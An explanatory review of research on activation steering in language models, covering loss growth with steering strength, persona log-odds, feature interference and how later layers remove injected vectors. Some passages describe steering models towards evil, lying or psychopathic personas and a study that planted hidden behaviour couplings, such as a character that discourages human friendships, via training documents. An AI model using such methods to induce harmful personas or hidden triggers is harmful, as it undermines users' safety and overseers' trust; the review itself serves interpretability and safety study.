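Normalisation also makes cross-entropy level off at high α, because the logits approach fixed values. In the simplified model without it, the gaps between logits keep growing with α, so cross-entropy eventually rises in proportion to α. A plateau in a real model is therefore a sign that normalisation is limiting the output in the way the proof describes.

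According to the budget table, the prompt fades gradually as α grows. A prompt with 10% of the squared length still reaches a proportional reader at about a third of its usual strength, and some of its content may affect the answer. The theorem doesn't determine how large α must be before the prompt effectively disappears.

### How well the predictions hold in real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The researchers contrasted these with either 500 texts about the opposite concept or 500 texts that the model under test wrote from an empty prompt.

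Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text matched the theory best. In every model, it formed a U-shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. MMLU accuracy also fell as steering towards evil grew stronger.

The researchers then took the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 and traced their probabilities from zero strength upwards. As strength increased, most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The pattern held when they built the vector from only 10 texts on each side and when they steered only the last token.

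This is a fairly weak test of the theory, because any push that raises several logits at different rates will tend to produce such peaks. Choosing tokens by their probability at α = 200 also favours those whose probability rises with steering. The theory makes a stricter prediction that the tokens with the highest M become the most probable under strong steering. This held when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers, where later blocks can still transform the push. With steering at early layers, the most probable tokens often had little to do with the concept.

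For the concept curves, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and steering early layers gave erratic results. Sometimes punctuation became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated without expressing the concept.

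Other mismatches came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Much of this early rise disappeared when the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that should not count as evil.

The judge's instructions also help resolve an apparent conflict between the theory and other experiments. The theory predicts that the target concept keeps becoming more common as steering gets stronger, whereas harmful answers in Cao and colleagues' experiments peaked and then disappeared. But Cao and colleagues counted only coherent answers, while the judge in the eleven-model tests, under the standard instructions, accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A page that repeats "murderous" would count in the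 eleven-model tests but not in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so the same model could produce both results.

### Why the quadratic law needs familiar data

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily reduces overall performance, but they assume in their proof that the model's probabilities match the data. Below, we extend their proof to show what happens when the probabilities don't match.

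Let p be the model's unsteered probabilities and q the actual frequencies in the data. Expanding the loss for small α then gives

change in loss ≈ α × (average of M under p − average of M under q) + ½ α² × Var(M)

where the variance is still taken under p. If p and q match, the two averages cancel and only the quadratic term remains. If the model expects the tokens that the vector favours more often than they actually occur, the first term is positive and even weak steering does noticeable damage. If the model expects them too rarely, the first term is negative and weak steering improves its predictions.

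For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, each with a probability of 50%. Steering adds α to the first token's logit and subtracts α from the second's. The table shows the exact change in cross-entropy, using natural logarithms.

| Actual frequency of the two tokens | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | +0.001 | +0.12 | +1.33 |
| 20% and 80% | +0.031 | +0.42 | +2.53 |
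| 80% and 20% | −0.029 | −0.18 | +0.13 |

At α = 0.05, the damage is about 25 times greater with the 20/80 data than with the 50/50 data. At α = 0.5, it is only 3.5 times greater, because the quadratic term accounts for more of the damage. So a mismatch in the wrong direction removes much of the protection that low strength normally provides, and anyone who tunes α on familiar text could underestimate the damage on other text.

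In the 80/20 case, steering first corrects the model's error and then overshoots. Liu and colleagues found results on reasoning tasks that fit this pattern, but they measured accuracy rather than cross-entropy, and other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Such a mismatch occurs when the model assigns the favoured tokens too much or too little probability, which can happen on familiar prompts and need not happen on unfamiliar ones. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when a test averages over many contexts, which would leave a U-shaped average even though steering helps on some prompts and harms on others. The tests on eleven models used general web text, so they are weak evidence for the curve's shape on specialised or unusual data.

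*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses a similar expansion to design steering vectors. The method records how often each feature of a sparse autoencoder is active in a target dataset and in the text to be steered, then estimates how a small push would change the distance between the two sets of frequencies. The estimate has a linear term, which vanishes when the frequencies already match, and a quadratic term.

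Morise notes that a vector built from the linear term alone has a sharper effect at low strength but can't account for the penalty of moving away from ordinary language at high strength. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the full method steered the model towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. As the steering strength α increased, the output matched the intended kind more often, but it became less fluent and was less often a correctly formed question. This decline began at lower strengths for questions about causes and questions asking for evidence.

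### Steering as a shift in the odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a different account of how a vector competes with a prompt. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a psychopath or that it should not. Examples in the prompt supply evidence, and steering changes the starting odds. In the notation used here, their equation is

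log-odds of the persona = b + aα + gN^k

where b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant g sets how much evidence the examples provide. The exponent k is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, so the equation predicts thresholds. With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, g = 1 and k = 0.5, the persona reaches a probability of 50% after 36 examples without steering, 16 at α = 1, 4 at α = 2, and none at α = 3.

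The same increase in steering strength can also change the persona's probability by very different amounts, depending on the prompt. With these values, raising α from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.2% to 1.8% when the prompt contains no examples, and from 12% to 50% when it contains 16. The shift in log-odds is identical, but with 16 examples the model was already close to the threshold. An experimenter who tested only the prompt without examples could conclude that the vector hardly works.

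A context that favours the opposite behaviour raises the threshold. By the equation, the strength needed to overrule the prompt grows in proportion to the opposing evidence. Under the quadratic law, damage to other predictions grows with the square of that strength, so it rises quickly as the opposing evidence increases. The study of sea stories found an asymmetry of this general kind, in which steering from calm to storm was easier than steering from storm to calm.

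Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave the models up to 128 example answers in the prompt and varied the steering strength at the layer where steering worked best. They fitted the four constants to part of the data and used them to predict the results at strengths they had left out.

For Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, partly because many of the points lie near 0 or 1. The number of examples needed to cross 50% is harder to predict, but the correlations were still 0.97 for Llama, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equation also predicted behaviour well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and in a task where the examples taught the model to swap sentiment labels.

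The equation describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. Its derivation assumes that different concepts barely overlap, so it leaves out interference and can't predict damage to unrelated abilities. Steering also usually worked at only one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The log-odds equation also differs from the power budget in how it treats the prompt. In the equation, the prompt's contribution stays the same and strong steering outweighs it, whereas under a fixed budget strong steering also shrinks the prompt's contribution. The two accounts nearly agree at low strengths, because a relative strength of 0.1 weakens the prompt by only about 0.5% under the budget. At high strengths, the log-odds equation predicts that the model will almost certainly adopt the persona, while the budget predicts that the model will stop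 responding to the question.

The results at high strengths favour the budget explanation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the S-shaped response held for multipliers between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond those ranges, behaviour moved towards chance, a probability of 0.5, even when the prompt contained many examples.

The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model that ignored the question and always gave the same answer would match the persona exactly half the time. Random damage could also produce results near 0.5. Checking whether the steered models gave the same answer to every question would help separate the two explanations.

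## How much interference does a steering vector cause?

The noise in this account comes from interference between overlapping features. It isn't random in the usual sense, because a language model computes the same probabilities every time it processes the same text. But it resembles random noise in any part of the model that reads a single feature, because it depends on small overlaps unrelated to that feature.

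If the overlaps were random, a steering vector would cause almost no false responses until it reached a certain length, and thousands soon after. Measured overlaps are less random, so some side effects start at much lower strengths. Other side effects don't come from overlap.

### What one reader receives

Take a reader that responds in proportion to the direction r of its own feature, and let every feature direction have length 1. After steering, it receives

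r·h′ = a + Σ aᵢ(r·fᵢ) + α(r·v) + r·e

Here a is the signal, the strength of the reader's own feature. The sum is cross-talk from the other features in the prompt, with strengths aᵢ and directions fᵢ. The steering vector adds α(r·v), which is more cross-talk for every reader except the intended one. The last term, e, is the part of the activation that the features don't account for.

The typical size of the cross-talk depends on the number of dimensions, d. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if feature directions are random, then for a given stored vector the responses of the inactive features' readers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of exactly the vector's length divided by √d.

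We can therefore define a reader's signal-to-interference ratio as the strength of its feature divided by this standard deviation. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, the ratio is

a√d / (‖h‖ √(1 + ρ²))

where ρ is the relative strength. Steering at ρ = 2 divides the ratio of every prompt feature by about 2.2. The divisor, √(1 + ρ²), is also the factor by which normalisation shrinks the prompt in the power-budget calculation, so both calculations describe the same loss.

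An injected vector of length L causes as much cross-talk for a random reader as L² unrelated features of strength 1 becoming active at once. For example, a vector of length 20 causes as much as 400 such features.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and carries 100,000 features in random directions, and each reader fires when it receives more than 1. These sizes are realistic. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and more than 128,000 output tokens. The final layer has a separate reader for each token. The threshold represents the negative biases that models learn. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), these biases suppress small spurious responses, but only while the total interference stays bounded.

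| Length of injected vector | Standard deviation of responses | Threshold, in standard deviations | Readers wrongly triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 6.4 | essentially none |
| 15 | 0.23 | 4.3 | about 1 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 3.2 | about 70 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 1.6 | about 5,500 |

At length 10, the chance that even one reader fires wrongly is about 1 in 130,000. Increasing the length from 15 to 20 raises the number of readers that fire wrongly from one to about 70. Each reader's response grows only in proportion to the vector's length, but the number of errors rises sharply because the tail of a normal distribution falls off faster than exponentially.

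A bound in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a similar answer. With the sizes in the example, it guarantees a 99% chance of no false response if at most about 120 features of strength 1 are active. That is equivalent to an injected vector of length 11, somewhat below the 15 in the table, as expected from a conservative bound.

The number of features has little effect on the steering vector length at which false responses begin. With a million features, the first would come at a length of about 13.5. Width matters more, since quadrupling the stream's dimensions would double the length from 15 to 30.

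If the vector points exactly along its feature, the intended reader fires once the vector's length passes 1, so the steering window in this idealised network runs from 1 to about 15. A vector whose cosine with the feature is only 0.1 must reach length 10, which leaves a much narrower window. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that vectors computed from contrasting examples can be impure in this way.

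### What the example leaves out

The prompt also causes cross-talk. Suppose it activates 25 features of strength 2, which gives the activation a length of 10. An injected vector of length 20 then wrongly triggers about 210 readers, compared with 70 without the prompt's cross-talk.

In a purely random model with normalisation, strong steering would mostly make the network miss features of the prompt rather than respond to absent ones. If normalisation rescales the steered activation back to length 10, the standard deviation of the responses returns to 0.16 and false responses become rare again. But the prompt's own features also shrink, from 2 to about 0.9, and roughly three quarters of their readers stop responding. Vompa points out that, in general, normalisation leaves the signal-to-interference ratio unchanged because it scales both by the same factor. A trained network may still produce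 false responses, because training can arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little, but it has not arranged the steering vector this way.

All readers in the example also have the same threshold. In one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, the thresholds range from 1.12 to 9.86, and a spread like that would make errors begin more gradually. Errors can also cluster. Li and colleagues found that when later units combine the responses of shared readers, a rare bad draw can make many of those units fail at once. A false response need not change the output, because later layers can correct some errors.

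### A transformer with real noise in it

*Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm* (Murphy, 2026) adds actual randomness, which nothing so far has involved, to two trained transformers, the language model GPT-2 small and the image classifier ViT-S. Wherever a component reads the residual stream, a modified LayerNorm rescales the activation to a fixed length, adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry, and rescales the result. Each model has 25 such reads, one before every attention and feed-forward block and one before the output.

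Because the activation has a fixed length, the noise limits how many different activations a component can tell apart. Murphy bounds the information that can pass through one read by

R = log A − H

where A is the surface area of the sphere on which normalised activations lie, and H is the entropy of the noisy result for a known activation. H measures how widely the noise spreads a single activation over the sphere, so more noise means a lower R. The actual information equals R only if the noisy activations cover the sphere evenly, and otherwise it is lower.

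Murphy fixed the total of R over all 25 reads and fine-tuned each model to reproduce the predictions of the noise-free original. The division of R among the reads was learned during training. Both models stayed close to the original while the total was above roughly 10,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and got steadily worse below that. The final read received the most precision, and attention blocks usually received less than the feed-forward blocks in the same layer.

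A total of 10,000 nats is an average of 400 per read. The approximation R ≈ ½(d − 1) ln(1 + 1/σ²) converts this to a noise level, where σ is the length of the noise relative to the activation. If every read used the same number of nats, σ would be about 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for ViT-S, which has half as many dimensions.

Murphy's results don't show that steering GPT-2 small is safe up to ρ = 0.7. Murphy tested random noise rather than steering vectors, and retrained all the weights to cope with it, whereas a steered model has had no such training. Random noise disturbs every reader by a similar small amount, but a steering vector has a much larger effect on the readers aligned with it.

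A steering vector is also the same at every token, so the model can't average it away. One of Murphy's tests suggests that this consistency matters. In ViT-S, shuffling the accumulated noise so that it was no longer related across positions brought the predictions closer to the original. In GPT-2 small, shuffling helped slightly, and only in later layers, while in early layers it did a little harm.

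### Interference in trained models has a pattern

Related features may overlap for a reason. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a network that represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails along a separate axis. It calls the overlap within the triangle structural interference, to distinguish it from incidental interference. Steering towards "rock" would interfere with "paper" but not with "heads".

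But features with unrelated meanings can also overlap. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) searched two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, for pairs of sparse-autoencoder features with unrelated meanings and overlapping directions. They judged meaning by comparing written descriptions of the features, and measured overlap by the cosine between their directions. Steering with one feature of a pair shifted the model's predictions towards words associated with the other, and the shift was larger for pairs that overlapped more. The reported effect size is a best case, because they tried strengths from −20 to 20 for each sentence and kept the most successful.

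Their features seem to overlap more than random directions would. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 14.5% of feature pairs had a cosine above 0.1, compared with the 1 or 2% expected for pairs of random directions in the model's 512 dimensions. Some of the excess may come from the autoencoder, since Shi and colleagues warn that autoencoders can split one feature into several.

Heavy overlap of this kind makes readers fire at much shorter steering vector lengths than in the worked example. There, the largest overlap between the steering vector and any of the 100,000 random readers in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.07, so none fires before length 15. A reader with an overlap of 0.4 fires at length 2.5. Side effects should therefore begin early and build up gradually, as they did when Anthropic steered features for gender bias and abortion within its "sweet spot".

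Overlap sometimes helps steering. *Look Before You Steer* compared a feature that had many close neighbours with an isolated one, and steering with the first reached a set level of refusal at a much lower strength. The paper attributes this to steering never being perfectly targeted.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the interference they found in the two small models occurs in larger ones. They put text associated with the overlapping features in front of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how often this moved words of the target type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens.

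| Target words | Text from overlapping features | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Science | 48.2% | 42.2% |

The gains are statistically significant but small. Gemma 2 9B showed no significant gain for science words, and the pattern did not clearly carry over for several other types of word. So models seem to share some interference, though less than one would expect from the paper's claim of reliable transfer.

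Another of their experiments fits the overlap account less well. When they built steering vectors from gradients for individual tokens instead of from feature directions, the effects were about ten times larger, but they hardly depended on how much the features overlapped.

Some parts of the network do behave much like random readers. Murphy replaced one noun in a sentence and measured how much of the resulting difference survived when each attention head of GPT-2 small computed its keys, the vectors it uses to determine which tokens to attend to. Most heads kept about as much as a random projection would. Seven heads in the middle layers kept far more, and six of those are known to be connected to copying earlier patterns in the text. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced steering vectors for refusal to particular heads, which turned them into outputs associated with words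 about refusal and harm, even when decoding the vector directly gave no such words.

### Side effects without overlap

Steering one behaviour can affect another even when the cosine between their steering vectors is close to zero. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait changed others. The paper concludes that steering with different vectors moves the model towards the same general behaviour.

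Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created this kind of link on purpose. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three fictional characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Training on the documents barely changed the model's behaviour by itself. But steering the model towards each character's first behaviour also produced the second, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. Steering had no such effect on a model that had not seen the documents.

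They then removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector, so that the two no longer overlapped. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. These are the best results over many layers and strengths. With only ten test questions, one answer changes a figure by ten points, so the differences between the two sets of figures mean little, but it is clear enough that the effect persisted. A plausible explanation is that the vector makes the model behave like Ducky, and the later layers then supply the rest of Ducky's character. If so, those layers are decoding the signal as they were trained to, and the result is not noise.

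### Why a steering vector is hard to take apart

Sparse autoencoders can split an activation into features, but running a steering vector through one may not show which features the vector will disturb. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) ran a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B through an autoencoder, and the strongest feature had a value of 95.0. When they put in a vector of zeros instead, the same feature was strongest, at 89.1, and most of the other leading features also matched.

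An autoencoder is trained on whole activations. It adds a constant to each feature to offset components that are present in every activation. Subtraction removes those components from a difference-of-means vector, so the constants dominate the result. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing components.

Autoencoders also can't represent negative amounts of a feature, although steering vectors often reduce features. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility examples, 51.2% were more active on the examples without the behaviour. A reduction in one feature can even appear as an increase in another. One feature that the vector should have reduced pointed almost opposite to a second feature, with a cosine of −0.82. The autoencoder's output showed the vector strengthening the second feature, even though that feature was rarely active on either set of examples.

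Mayne and colleagues argue from this that the effect of a steering vector may depend on the activation it is added to. The vector weakens the first feature if that feature is active, but may activate its near-opposite if it is absent. They illustrate the argument with a diagram and leave the measurement to future work. Thresholds alone, however, make some dependence unavoidable. For example, if a reader fires above 1 and a steering vector adds 0.3 to what it receives, the vector makes it fire on a prompt where it already receives 0.8, but not on one where it receives 0.1. A fixed list of features therefore can't describe what such a vector does.

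Other methods don't pass the vector through an autoencoder. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) steers the model, lets it write, and measures which features are more active in the resulting text. Steering with a feature that represents months significantly affected other features but not the months feature itself. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits steering vectors into simpler ones, steers with each, and has a language model describe how the answers changed. It uses a single intermediate strength, so the descriptions may not hold at high strength. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) presents a tool that identified the concepts behind steering vectors in Qwen3.6-27B about as well as the best existing method. However, identifying a vector's main concept doesn't measure how much the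 vector disturbs everything else.

### Is the residual stream linear enough for this?

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt points out that adding a vector at one layer changes every later term in the residual stream's sum, because each layer computes its contribution from what came before, through normalisation and other nonlinear steps. The fact that the stream is a sum therefore doesn't guarantee that an added vector will have a simple, predictable effect, though people often assume it does. Networks with no residual stream have the same trivial kind of linearity. Hewitt accepts that additive steering often works, but argues that researchers should justify it by its results and not by the architecture.

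The objection is correct. The formula for a reader's response is exact only for the first linear step at the point of injection, before normalisation. Later layers can amplify the interference or remove it. The number of wrongly triggered readers therefore estimates the disturbance entering the network, and the damage to the output may be larger or smaller.

Most interference would be harmless if, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) propose in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the activation space contains many directions that have no effect on the output. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, such as politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. Classifiers gave the outputs nearly the same trait scores with and without the random vectors. However, the random vectors had length 1, which may have been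 small compared with the steering vector.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath matched the vectors' lengths and compared the logits directly, adding a second vector at right angles to the steering vector had a large effect. On Qwen, the formality vector moved the logits by 43.7, and the added vector moved them by another 40.9. They point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits more, by 57.8, so the ratio of the effect of adding to the effect of replacing is 0.71. But replacing a vector moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one of the same length at right angles, so we would expect a ratio of 0.71 if all these directions disturbed the output equally. All five of Qwen's ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. The random vectors therefore did interfere with the output, but the trait classifiers did not detect it.

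Vectors at right angles to each other can also produce the same behaviour. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, gradient descent can find about 800 steering vectors, all at right angles to each other, that make the model answer in code. The search starts with one such vector at layer 8 and looks for others that lead to the same activations at layer 16. The original vector has length 7 and the others have length around 20. Those shortened to 7 no longer work.

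A single linear reader probably doesn't explain why all 800 perpendicular vectors produce code. The squares of its cosines with the vectors can add up to at most 1, so at least one cosine must be 0.035 or less. For all 800 vectors to trigger the reader, its threshold would have to be so low that at least 5% of random vectors of the same length would trigger it too. That would be easy to check, but it seems doubtful because Raj's random vectors had little effect in other models. More likely, several readers can each switch the model into code, or the layers in between respond nonlinearly. The vectors do combine to some extent, since averages of them also produce code once scaled back up.

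### Where Shannon's capacity does not apply

Communication theory has a famous formula for how much a noisy channel can carry. With d dimensions, signal power P and independent Gaussian noise of power N, the capacity is

C = (d/2) log(1 + P/N)

This is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with as few errors as desired. The formula assumes that the sender and receiver can agree on the best possible code. In a language model the receivers are already fixed, and a steering vector sends them one unchanging message, so it can't spread information over many tokens to protect it from errors. We therefore can't calculate how much control a steering vector gives by putting its length in for P.

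The formula also assumes that the noise stays the same as the signal gets stronger, but the cross-talk from steering grows with α. Suppose the intended reader receives a signal of α, and the typical disturbance at other readers is √(1 + (0.1α)²), where the 1 comes from the prompt and the 0.1α from steering. The table compares the ratio of signal to disturbance with the ratio for a channel whose noise stays at 1.

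| Strength (α) | Ratio with fixed noise | Ratio with cross-talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.95 |

With fixed noise, more power always helps. With cross-talk the ratio never exceeds 10, however strong the steering.

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that Murphy uses to compare activations, does carry over. No later computation on a noisy reading can recover a distinction that the reading has lost. This limit applies to each reading separately. The residual stream keeps its contents after a component reads it, so a later layer may still pick up a feature that an earlier one missed.

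## Why do weak injections have little effect?

If every reader responded in proportion to what it received, halving the steering strength α would halve the effect, and no injection would be too weak to matter. But language models often hardly react to a small push. At least three mechanisms can cause this:

- Dilution: later layers keep adding to the residual stream, so the injected vector becomes a smaller share of it.
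- Removal: later layers write something that cancels the injected vector.
- Insensitivity: the vector is still in the stream, but the readers don't respond to small changes.

All three leave the output nearly unchanged, but they should look different inside the model.

| Mechanism | Length of the injected component in later layers | Its share of the activation | Expected result of doubling a small α |
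|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Stays the same | Shrinks | About twice the effect |
| Removal | Shrinks | Shrinks | Twice the effect, or more if later layers can cancel only so much |
| Insensitivity | Stays the same | Stays the same | No effect until the push crosses a threshold |

### Dilution as the stream grows

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason why the stream grows. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the squared length of the sum averages L, so its length is about √L. By this rule, a vector injected at layer 8 is half as strong relative to the stream by layer 32.

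Growth is often faster than that. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found that activations in GPT2-XL lengthen by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. An injection with a relative strength ρ of 0.5 at layer 5 would therefore have a ρ of about 0.1 at layer 41, even if no layer changed it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that growth is especially fast when updates point partly in the direction of the existing stream, which is to be expected because each layer computes its update from that stream.

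Heimersheim and Turner suspect that the growth in activations is useful. A layer reads only the normalised activation, which makes it hard to cancel an old feature exactly. It is easier to write new features 4.5% larger, so that they gradually overshadow the old ones. But Heimersheim and Turner also found models whose activations shrink over some layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) studied 16 trained models and interprets the growth differently, as a sign that the learned scaling factors in the normalisation steps give each layer information about its depth.

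Dilution can't fully explain weak steering, because it shrinks the prompt's content from the same layer by the same factor, and that content still shapes the output. Later layers read the content and write their results back at those layers' larger scale. They could do the same for an injected vector if they responded to it.

### Removal by later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*) compared each layer's update with the existing stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. After the first few layers, most updates in the first half of the network pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that those layers tend to erase what it already contains. Around the middle, updates abruptly switched to mostly reinforcing the stream. The measurement covers the stream as a whole, so it can't show which features a layer erases.

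In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether injected vectors are removed in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected vectors for concepts such as betrayal and origami, then compared the steered and unsteered activations at every later layer. The component along the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially across these layers, and the cosine between the two activations rose back towards 1.

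Only the decay in the injected component's length is good evidence of removal, because dilution alone would restore the cosine. For example, a perpendicular injection at ρ = 0.5 lowers the cosine to 0.89, and if the stream then grows 4.9-fold, the cosine returns to 0.995 with the injected vector fully intact. Dilution doesn't change the length of the injected component, so if that length shrinks, later layers must have written something in the opposite direction.

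Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the model could use the signal before it faded. In one test, they injected a vector while the model read a sentence and asked it whether it had detected an injected thought. The injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. After the researchers corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy at detecting injections seemed to reach 97.3%, but the same injections pushed it just as hard towards "yes" when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts towards "yes" on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999.

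The model also did well on two tests where a general shift towards "yes" can't help, as long as the injection was made in an early layer. When only one of ten sentences had received an injection, the model picked the right one up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When two sentences had received injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best results came from injections at layers 2 and 3. Accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond about layer 8 in the first test and layer 10 in the second.

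Attention seems to carry the signal forward. After an injection at layer 2 into one of five sentences, that sentence gained the most attention from the final token in all 32 heads of layer 3. The answer took more layers to form. Directly decoding the final token's activation gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by chance.

Hahami and colleagues conclude that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, and because the network washes the signal out. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is less convincing because a late injection passes through fewer layers that could remove it. The experiment also used unit-length vectors and the same range of α at early and late layers, so the late injections were weaker relative to the stream. Repeating the test at constant ρ would show how much of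 the failure came from this difference in relative strength.

Models also seem to be limited in how much of an injection they can remove. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually cleaning up a noisy draft. Probes can read from the activations how far the cleaning has progressed. When the researchers altered this signal at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the change, and in the final blocks the probes gave nearly the same readings as without steering, but extreme settings left a lasting difference. This is what we would expect if a model can cancel weak injections but not strong ones, although the experiment followed only one property in an unusual kind of language model.

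### A fading component can leave an effect behind

A signal can fade along its original direction because later layers rewrite it in another form. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracked the shifts caused by vectors trained to improve reasoning. The shifts became less aligned with one another in the middle layers, but their cosine similarity stayed above 0.3 and rose again in later layers. There, the shifts were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers. *Steering Awareness* similarly found that, in a model trained to detect steering, the disturbances from 18 concepts turned steadily towards one shared direction between layers 28 and 41. Measuring only along the injected vector would miss most of such a signal.

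The rest of the prompt can also undo an edit. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as English-to-Spanish translation, with the answers shuffled. They then replaced the activation at the final token with the one produced by correctly matched examples. Replacing it at one layer gave less than 2% of the benefit of replacing it at that layer and every later one. The shuffled examples were still present at the other tokens, so attention could probably bring the wrong information back.

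Steering with a vector as long as the natural difference between the two activations also had little effect. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and chose settings where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical.

But an injection's effect depends on what later layers read as well as on its length, so a small edit can be enough. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move. They changed the stored state by adding a difference of means, restricted to 16 dimensions, at a single token. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another. Random edits of the same rank succeeded about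 2% of the time.

### Why a network might suppress small disturbances

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for layers to be insensitive to small changes in the features they read. When features overlap, cross-talk makes the values each layer receives slightly wrong. If the layer computes with those values, for example by checking whether two features are both present, its output is slightly wrong too. The next layer starts from that output, and the error can grow exponentially with depth.

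Their solution is to put an error-correction layer after every computing layer. It reads the features, writes each one to its own set of neurons, and rounds the value of each neuron towards the nearest whole number. Between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

round(x) = 3 × [max(0, x − 1/3) − max(0, x − 2/3)]

It gives 0 for any input below 1/3 and 1 for any input above 2/3. The table shows what happens when we apply it repeatedly.

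| Input | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A disturbance of 0.3 disappears immediately, while one of 0.7 becomes indistinguishable from a feature that is really present. Repetition also sharpens the boundary between these outcomes, so inputs of 0.45 and 0.55 end up at opposite extremes.

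Hänni and colleagues prove that, with these layers, a network of width d can carry out deep computations on roughly d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof applies to sufficiently large networks made only of feed-forward layers, and it assumes that every feature is either on or off and that few are on at once. It shows only that error correction makes such computation possible, and a trained network may work differently. Hänni and colleagues also acknowledge that their view of neural computation could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

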